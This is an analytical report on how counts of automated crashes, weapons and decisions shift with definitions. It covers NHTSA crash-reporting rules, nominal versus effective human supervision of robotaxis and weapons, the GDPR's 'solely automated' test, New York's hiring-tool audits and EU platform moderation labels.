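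The ADS estimate may be too high. NHTSA based it partly on reports filed under earlier versions of the order, which required companies to report every ADS crash, even minor ones. By September 2026, Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a private tracker, had matched 2,686 reports to the fleets it follows. That is about half the number NHTSA expects in one year, though the tracker's lists do not cover every vehicle. One of these reports, from January, involves a car in San Francisco operated by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, with a recorded speed of 2 mph.

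Both of those figures are counts of reports. In a presentation for NHTSA, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) instead counted unique crashes and found 1,493 in which an ADS was engaged during the 30-second window.

The most recent release, in November, covers crashes up to September 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with air bags deployed in the first nine months of the year, 414 of them off the highway. Both the highway and off-highway figures had more than doubled in a year. The 2025 amendment can't explain that rise, because crashes with air-bag deployments were already reportable. More driving with the system on could explain at least part of it.

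### How the figures moved without any change on the road

Other trends that span June 2025 are harder to interpret because NHTSA amended the reporting criteria that month. Companies had previously reported any ADS crash that caused any damage, but the amendment excluded some of the most minor ones. It also excluded Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only qualifying result. NHTSA narrowed the pedestrian and cyclist criterion as well, from crashes that "involved" a vulnerable road user to crashes in which a vehicle struck one.

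Most duplicate reports are also no longer required. A robotaxi's carmaker, the developer of its driving system and the operator of its fleet may share responsibility for it, and each might previously have filed a report on the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information, so a single crash that once filled three rows in the files could now fill one. NHTSA provides an incident number for linking reports, but it may be missing or wrong when a company leaves out or mistypes the vehicle's identification number. IIHS still complains of many duplicate records, often with contradictory details.

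NHTSA then changed its charts, which used to sort crashes by whether the vehicle was equipped with an ADS and now sort them by the type of system engaged before the crash. Consider a car that has a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic and a Level 2 feature for other roads. If it crashed in town with the Level 2 feature on, the crash would have appeared under ADS in the old charts and would appear under Level 2 in the new ones. The new method is better, since the Level 3 feature had nothing to do with the crash. But it moves crashes from one column to the other without changing the total, and a reader who compares an old chart with a new one could mistake this for a change in safety. The charts also leave out crashes where the type of system is unknown.

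The series also has a break before June 2025. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an earlier amendment that revised the definition of "engaged" starting in May 2023. To build one consistent series since 2021, a researcher would have to apply a single rule to every individual report, which may be impossible where the older forms lack the necessary details.

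### Systems in the wrong category

NHTSA acknowledges on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that under earlier versions of the order some companies misreported Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2. The agency is working with them to correct the errors but does not say how many there were.

If a company wrongly labels a Level 2 system as an ADS, it will report scrapes that it had no duty to report, and NHTSA can later move or remove them. If it wrongly labels an ADS as Level 2, it may conclude that it doesn't have to report the scrapes at all, and NHTSA can't correct a report that was never filed. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to make the ADS count too low than too high, unless companies mislabelled far more Level 2 systems as ADS than the reverse.

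Even a correct entry may not describe the kind of crash the statistics are meant to count. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), IIHS researchers examined reports on Level 4 vehicles and excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving manually, or there had been no crash. They judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be less severe than those people normally report to the police, and kept only the 22% that were, or might have been, serious enough for a police report. At those rates, 1,000 records would include 750 crashes, of which about 165 would be kept.

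### What a company knows about its own crashes

A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of, and the order does not require it to look for others. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include customer complaints, lawsuits and news stories as well as data from the vehicle. A company must report an allegation without waiting to verify it. Late or missing reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

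This matters most for Level 2 cars, whose drivers are mostly private owners. Some cars send data to their maker within moments of a crash, including whether the driver-assistance system was on. Others record little and transmit nothing, so the maker depends on the owner to report the crash and mention that the system was on in the 30 seconds before it. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data on 95 of them and the other hears from 20 owners, so the first appears to have almost five times as many crashes. NHTSA warns readers about this and advises against assuming the reports represent all crashes.

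Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford was receiving data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia a month later when investigators called. If a company can miss fatal crashes for weeks, it presumably never hears of many crashes where an air bag deployed but no one was seriously hurt.

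Tesla's 85% share of the Level 2 reports therefore doesn't establish that its cars had 85% of the crashes. Tesla can often confirm through vehicle data that the system was on, and marks such reports "Verified Engaged". Lambert also believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's. Having many users and good data could explain Tesla's share, but so could a worse system, and the counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

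ADS fleets have less of this problem. Their operators tend to monitor the vehicles closely, and the vehicles carry many sensors, so NHTSA usually receives timely and detailed reports. The federal figures are therefore most complete for the systems with the lowest reporting thresholds. More complete reporting and lower thresholds both raise the ADS count relative to the Level 2 count.

### The three fields a company can withhold

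NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. A company has to justify each claim, but the information stays out of the public files until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim.

Lambert found that Tesla withholds all three on virtually every Level 2 report, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their written accounts. Without the version, the public can't separate crashes involving FSD from those involving Autopilot, Tesla's more basic Level 2 system. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on newly identified deaths in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but could say only that either Autopilot or FSD was on. This also weakens Motorhead's argument about FSD, because the count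 of 950 air-bag crashes covers all Tesla driver assistance.

Lambert can sometimes recover some of the missing details by matching the fields Tesla leaves public, such as the city, month, time and speed, with local news and police statements. He matched one filing to a collision in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, in July 2026, in which a Tesla turning left failed to give way to a motorcycle and three people died. Tesla's July filings included four fatal crashes, counting this one, and seven deaths, so the figure for the month depends on whether crashes or deaths are counted.

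This method is slow and works best for crashes that reach the news. Teoh and colleagues relied on the written accounts to decide which Level 4 crashes were serious enough to include. Nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla could do the same for Tesla's Level 2 crashes, so outsiders are least able to check the category with the most reports from a single company.

### The argument over who should report

NHTSA says it set lower thresholds for ADS because an ADS performs the whole driving task without a driver's involvement, and this greater control over the vehicle warrants closer oversight. This makes practical sense, since even a 2 mph scrape in a driverless car results from the system's driving, while a minor scrape in a Level 2 car may reflect the driver more than the software. A Level 2 driver may also correct the system's errors before they do any harm. The argument is weaker for test cars with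 a monitor at the wheel, which fall under the same thresholds.

The carmakers want NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. The Alliance argues that the driver is in control of such a car and that the agency already receives owner complaints and other mandatory reports. The change would leave no federal count of Level 2 crashes and, on NHTSA's estimates, remove 3,704 of 9,129 first reports a year, or about 41%. NHTSA replies that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. The other mandatory reports are a poor substitute because they arrive quarterly, depend on someone alleging a defect and don't identify which vehicles have a Level 2 system or an ADS.

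The Alliance has a stronger point about the burden. NHTSA allows two hours for each report and puts the total at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. But companies must also screen crashes that they don't have to report. According to the Alliance, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate programme, though not all of them involved cars with driver assistance. If each took 15 minutes to screen, the time NHTSA allows its own staff to review a simple report, that would add 4,500 hours a year, or nearly a quarter of NHTSA's estimate. The work will also grow, because Level 2 features were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. The burden is a better reason to make screening faster, and perhaps to raise the reporting thresholds, than to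 end the reports.

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products for consumers, supported renewal in its comments of May 2026 but objected that companies could redact their accounts of crashes on public roads. It also wanted any company technically able to receive data from its cars to be required to identify and report their crashes, whether or not it currently uses the data that way. NHTSA answered that "notice" already covers information from any source and that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information.

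The answer about notice does not address the problem in the Ford case, where the company did not hear about a death from any source for two weeks. Consumer Reports' proposal would have covered that case. Adopting the proposal would probably make the Level 2 count jump without an increase in crashes, and the count would still omit cars that cannot send data.

### When the order expires

NHTSA issued the current order on 24 April 2025 for a three-year term, so it expires in April 2028 unless the agency replaces or extends it. Other published expiry dates apply to earlier versions of the order. Inside Global Tech gave June 2024, three years after the original order. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a note from the law firm Honigman, gave April 2026, three years after the second amendment.

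The paperwork has a separate time limit. Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from companies, and NHTSA obtained a three-year approval in March 2023. In May 2026 it asked for another three years, without changing the order itself. Companies have continued to file reports, including on crashes from that summer.

NHTSA has not made the order a permanent rule. According to Honigman, the agency had announced that it would propose one, but in its May 2026 notice it still described the rulemaking as planned. To make a permanent rule, NHTSA would have to publish a proposal and take comments. The Alliance prefers that process to an order that the agency can impose by itself. A permanent rule could also change the counts again, because NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window during the rulemaking.

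## Human supervision: safety drivers, remote staff and weapon operators

NHTSA's crash files do not show whether the person watching over an Avride test car, or a Tesla running FSD, had a realistic chance of preventing the crash. That depends on five things:

- presence, either in the vehicle or at a screen
- an assigned duty to watch, which an ordinary passenger doesn't have
- information about what the system is doing and what is around it
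- time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm
- power to stop the system, such as a brake pedal or an abort button

A person who is present and has the duty to supervise provides only nominal supervision unless they also have the information, time and power to do it effectively.

Supervision can go from effective to nominal within seconds. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, but according to Just Security each drone could adjust its path and strike even after losing its radio link. An operator whose link dropped was still on duty but could no longer see the drone's video or call off the strike.

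Most definitions require only presence and duty. At SAE Level 2, the driver must watch the road, and the car stays at Level 2 even if fog hides the hazard or the driver has half a second to react. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, it matters whether someone is monitoring in order to intervene immediately, but not whether they could do so in time. The US federal order requires even less, since an ADS counts as an ADS with or without a safety operator. A practical reason for this is that an official can establish presence and duty from a staff rota or an owner's manual, while an investigator has to reconstruct the other three conditions for each event.

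The numbers of nominally and effectively supervised crashes could differ greatly. Suppose someone was assigned to watch in each of 100 crashes. In 30 of them the supervisor couldn't see the hazard, and in another 40 the hazard appeared less than a second before impact. All 100 crashes were nominally supervised, but at most 30 were effectively supervised.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

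People are bad at monitoring machines that usually work. For *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a steady level caught far fewer of its misses than people whose automation alternated between higher and lower reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people did it well with both kinds of automation.

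*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test closer to everyday driving. Drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable driving system for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that supervision requires drivers to understand that they have to act, not just to watch the road.

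Those drivers arguably met all five conditions, so even effective supervision gives a person only a chance to prevent harm. The study may overstate the problem for professionals, because a trained safety driver who knows the car's weak points might do better than a volunteer with half an hour's experience. Even among the volunteers, 55 of 76 avoided the object.

Koopman and Widen describe a series of collisions on public roads between emergency vehicles and cars using one driving automation system, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. A common theme was that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive and to prevent its own use in unsuitable conditions. The eventual recall was not based on a single reproducible fault.

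As a system improves, its supervisor sees fewer failures and has less reason to stay alert. This is a problem for any statistic that sorts events by supervision, because a company could report the same number of supervised miles each year while the supervision became less effective.

### Three jobs around a robotaxi

Robotaxi companies employ people in at least three supporting roles. A safety driver sits at the wheel and watches the whole trip. A remote adviser helps when a vehicle can't proceed or its software can't determine how to, for example by confirming that it may go around an obstacle. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. J3016 calls the adviser's work "remote assistance" and the remote driver's work "remote driving".

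| | Safety driver | Remote adviser | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they pay attention | The whole trip | Mainly when the car asks | While driving the car |
| Who steers and brakes | ADS, unless the driver takes over | ADS | Remote driver |
| Power over the car | Direct | Advice, which the ADS can reject | Direct, after a network delay |

A car with a remote adviser is still driving itself, whereas a car with a remote driver is driven by a person who is somewhere else. A passenger may not notice the difference, because the driver's seat is empty in both.

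In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, but none would disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The frequency of these interventions is the most direct measure of the vehicles' observed autonomy.

Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 remote advisers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each adviser helps one car at a time, they can give at most 4,200 minutes of help an hour. That averages 84 seconds per car per hour if the whole fleet is on the road, or 168 seconds if half of it is. The number of interventions remains unknown, because 84 seconds could be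 one long consultation or 28 answers of three seconds each.

With one adviser for every 43 cars, advisers cannot watch every car continuously, and they are out of the loop between requests. The average also does not show surges in demand. A power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo vehicles (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). With 70 advisers on duty, that would be about 23 stalled cars each.

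Remote staff also see the road after a delay, which averaged between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that answered Markey's question. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for advisers in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. A car at 30 mph covers 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. The delay may not matter if the car has stopped to wait for an answer, but it matters a great deal to someone steering. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Tesla, whose remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph, was one of two companies that gave no figures for delay.

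The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser. This event is hard to classify by fault, because a person gave the wrong information and the ADS did the driving. An illegal pass without a collision would not appear in the federal crash files.

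Markey argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies reply that their systems can perform every driving task safely without it. Knowing how often staff intervene would help but wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a car that requests help at every traffic cone could be safer than one that proceeds when uncertain. A more useful disclosure would separate requests from the car, advice that the car rejected, and minutes of remote driving. Markey has said he will introduce a bill with reporting requirements for remote operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

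### Crashes with a remote driver

Federal statistics can count a crash as an ADS crash even when a remote driver was driving. In Houston, a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end residential road, and a remote driver took over, steered it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla included this in its ADS crash reports, possibly because the federal order also covers crashes that happen within 30 seconds after the ADS stops driving.

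According to Walford, the Houston report was the first in which Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" as the type of driver, although crashes in July 2025 and January 2026 had also involved remote intervention. A search of that field for remote drivers would therefore find only one of the three crashes.

Whether such crashes belong in the ADS total depends on what the total is for. A researcher measuring how well the software drives should exclude them, because a human was steering, but a city counting the collisions a robotaxi service causes should include them, since the remote driver took over only because the car had got stuck.

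### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon is more demanding than the rules for cars. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an operator-supervised autonomous weapon must let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The weapon's design must therefore give operators both the time and the power to intervene, but meeting this requirement does not establish that the operator in a particular battle was looking at the screen.

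Operator-supervised weapons still count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so this definition depends on what its users intend, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do. Anduril's Altius, whose operators reportedly approve each target, could therefore meet both definitions.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group" instead of each individual target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a general class such as one model of tank is too broad. Just Security describes a borderline case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking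 the group the operator selected, so an attack that began as semi-autonomous could count as autonomous by the time it ended.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people
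- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. An analyst told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

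A weapon supervised by an operator may still need senior review. An operator-supervised drone that seeks out enemy vehicles to attack needs it, while an operator-supervised gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship does not. The number of senior reviews is therefore a poor measure of the number of autonomous weapons.

### A count of reviews that nobody publishes

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, but the US already had autonomous weapons. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said the department had been working with such systems "for decades" and gave the examples of Aegis destroyers and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Both statements appear in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

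The Pentagon stopped giving even that much information after it revised the directive in January 2023. Officials repeatedly declined to say whether any weapon had gone through review. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" about the process in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so there is no current public count.

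Congress gets more information than the public does. A law requires the defence secretary to report to the congressional defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Legislative text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, provides for notifying the committees of any waiver within 30 days. The Pentagon should also have records of the weapons it exempts, because the directive calls for officials to document each exemption before development and again before fielding. Together, these documents could show how many weapons officials reviewed, how many they exempted and how many received waivers.

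In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the review process into law and specify what supervision requires. Weapons would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control. Controllers would therefore need both the information and the power to supervise, two conditions that most definitions omit. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress could then see how often autonomous weapons go wrong, as well as how many of these weapons officials have approved.

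### One arsenal, four tallies

*ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2021) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates such a weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when something matches a general target profile, so the user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place. Both the Red Cross and the Pentagon include weapons that an operator can override, but only the Red Cross includes mines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

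A hypothetical arsenal contains 20 Phalanx guns protecting a base, 50 loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack, and 200 anti-vehicle mines. The loitering munitions resemble the Harpy, an Israeli model from the early 1990s that detects and destroys radar transmitters. Just Security describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. In this example, operators cannot recall the loitering munitions after launch.

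| Inclusion rule | Phalanx guns | Loitering munitions | Mines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous under the Pentagon's definition | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Needs senior review | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Autonomous under the Red Cross definition | 20 | 50 | 200 | 270 |
| No operator can intervene after activation | 0 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

A compiler may count or exclude the Phalanx guns, depending on whether the criterion is the ability to select targets, the need for approval or the absence of an override. The total also depends on the unit counted. The Pentagon reviews types of weapon, so all 50 munitions would add only one to a count of reviewed systems.

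No weapon in the arsenal changes class depending on the procedure for using it. If the arsenal also had 100 drones that could choose their own targets but were required to wait for approval, the Red Cross definition would exclude them as long as the operators really did choose each target. The Pentagon's total would be 170 if "can" refers only to what the drones are able to do, and 70 if it also refers to what they are permitted to do.

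### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over the definition. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which said the text was not yet public. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the experts' final report "significantly watered down" but reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

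A definition had been proposed, and the dispute in November was mainly about legal force and timing. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November the governments pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said the effort to establish rules had "run aground".

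Even an agreed definition can leave it unclear whether a supervised weapon counts as autonomous. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the common description of autonomous weapons: once activated, they can identify, select and engage targets "without human intervention". This could mean that the weapon doesn't need anyone to intervene, or that nobody is in a position to do so. On the first reading, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even if its crew is watching. On the second, a navy could keep the gun outside rules on autonomous weapons by assigning a sailor to watch the screen, even if the sailor wouldn't have time to stop it.

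## "Solely automated": decisions about people and content

A bank or an employer, like a navy, can assign someone just to watch a screen, so laws on automated decisions about people must specify how much a person has to contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. Three legal tests now in use set different thresholds.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

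New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. CIO Dive reported that the city published its final rule in 2023 and set enforcement to begin on 5 July that year. The rule covers a tool if the employer considers only its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached on other grounds, including human judgment.

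US federal agencies apply a different test to their own AI. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights or safety.

### One hiring tool under three tests

Suppose a hiring tool scores 10,000 applicants and recommends rejecting 8,000 of them. A company in Berlin, a company in New York and a US federal agency all use it. Whether the 8,000 rejections count as automated depends on where the employer is and what its recruiters do with the score:

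| Use of the score | GDPR: solely automated | New York: substantially assists or replaces | US federal: principal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low scorers by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter clicks "approve" without opening the application | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter reads each application, but the score has the most weight | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Recruiter reads each application, and the score is a minor factor | No | No | Probably not |

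The recruiter who only clicks is a nominal reviewer. If "solely" is read literally, hiring that person reduces the Berlin company's count of automated rejections from 8,000 to zero. European data protection authorities reject that reading. Under their guidelines on Article 22, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

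In New York and Washington, the click makes no difference by itself, because both tests depend on how much weight the output carries. But the employer can cite the click as evidence of human review. If the New York company states that its recruiters also consider each application and give it more weight than the score, the tool falls outside Local Law 144. The federal agency could likewise describe the score as background information. The recruiters may still only be clicking, and a rejected applicant cannot find out.

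People also misread the New York test as narrower than it is. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described the law as applying to employers who "depend solely on AI" to screen applicants, but that is only one of the three ways a tool can be covered. An employer who relied on that description could conclude that any human involvement would exempt them from the law.

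### When a credit score is itself a decision

The EU's highest court dealt with a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down an applicant, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the individual factors or their weights. It also said its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

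The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, held that it was, if lenders draw strongly on the score.

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met, and the court found all of them satisfied:

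- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

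The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. Companies could then circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The court did not have to decide how carefully a bank employee must review a score, because it placed the decision before the employee's involvement. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that even if people at the banks took part, they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. Under the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring remains subject to the law even if a lender's employee nominally reviews the score.

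However, the result depends on what the banks do. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, noted that a factual finding about their behaviour turned the score into a decision. Suppose two banks each buy 1,000 scores from the same agency. One refuses nearly everyone with a low score, while the other talks to these applicants and lends to half of them. The first bank's scores could count as automated decisions and the second bank's might not, although the same software produced them all. The test therefore depends partly on observed autonomy, and the agency may not know how its clients behave.

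The judgment could greatly affect hiring tools. If an outside vendor scores applicants and employers reject almost everyone below a certain score, the vendor is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the Berlin company built its own tool, there is no third party, and the case depends on whether the recruiter's click is real human involvement.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Organisations must inform the people affected, but they don't have to report each decision to a central register. The GDPR therefore doesn't generate statistics on automated decisions, even though the definition of "solely automated" is important in court.

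### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144 creates more public records. An employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. The employer must also post the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the best-known attempt to measure the law's effect. 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and transparency notices that the law requires them to publish. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and transparency notices from 13.

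Those figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the absence of an audit does not prove a breach. Some of the other 373 employers may not have used a scoring tool, some may have used one and concluded that it did not substantially assist or replace their discretion, and some may have broken the law. Employers have substantial discretion over whether their own tools are in scope, and someone searching a careers page cannot tell these cases apart. The study's title refers to this ambiguity.

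Calculating a compliance rate from the 18 audits requires knowing how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody outside the companies knew. If 20 did, including the 18 with audits, compliance was 90%, but if 200 did, it was 9%.

The count of audits may also have been slightly too low, because a searcher could miss an audit that an employer had posted. According to Columbia News Service, the researchers reported that most employers that complied buried the information among other disclosures or wrote it in technical and legal jargon.

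The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews.

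City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one compliance problem. The Comptroller's team applied the same law to the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Some of those instances may not be violations, and several may involve the same company.

This is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the students' 18 audits, but like them, it can easily miss employers that have published nothing. The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. An employer that privately decides its tool isn't covered can therefore stay out of every count. The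 city has since promised more proactive enforcement. If it follows through, recorded violations may rise even if employers behave better.

### How platforms label their own moderation

Decisions about online content leave a much larger record. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post, limit its reach or suspend an account, and to send each statement of reasons to a public database. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reports 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, and classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

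The platforms supply those labels themselves. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets the technical rules for filing, requires a platform to state whether it detected the content by automated means and, separately, whether the decision about what to do was fully, partially or not automated.

If software finds a nude photograph and removes it without anyone looking, both the detection and the decision are automated. If software flags the photograph and a moderator decides to remove it, only the detection is automated. Partial automation covers cases in between, such as software that proposes a removal for a moderator to confirm. Like the phrase "in the loop", the label does not show how closely the moderator looked.

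Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms ranged across nearly the whole spectrum:

| Platform | Statements filed | How it labelled its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated |
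| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated, after non-automated detection |
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost all not automated |

Some of this variation may be real, since platforms moderate different material in different ways. But the platforms' transparency reports often contradict their database entries. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation. Pinterest reported very high levels of solely automated moderation, although it had labelled nearly all its database decisions as partially automated.

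The contradiction at Meta goes back to the start of the database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, covered the database's first 100 days. In its transparency reports for that year, Meta said it had automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content from Facebook and 75.1 million from Instagram, or 94% and 98% of the respective totals. None of Meta's database entries recorded a fully automated decision.

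The researchers suggest that Meta may have considered its decisions only partially automated because human reviewers check the accuracy of its software. They disagree with that reading because nobody takes part in the individual removal. If the database is meant to describe decisions, their argument is better, because someone who checks a sample of last week's removals is supervising the system but not the removal of a particular photograph today.

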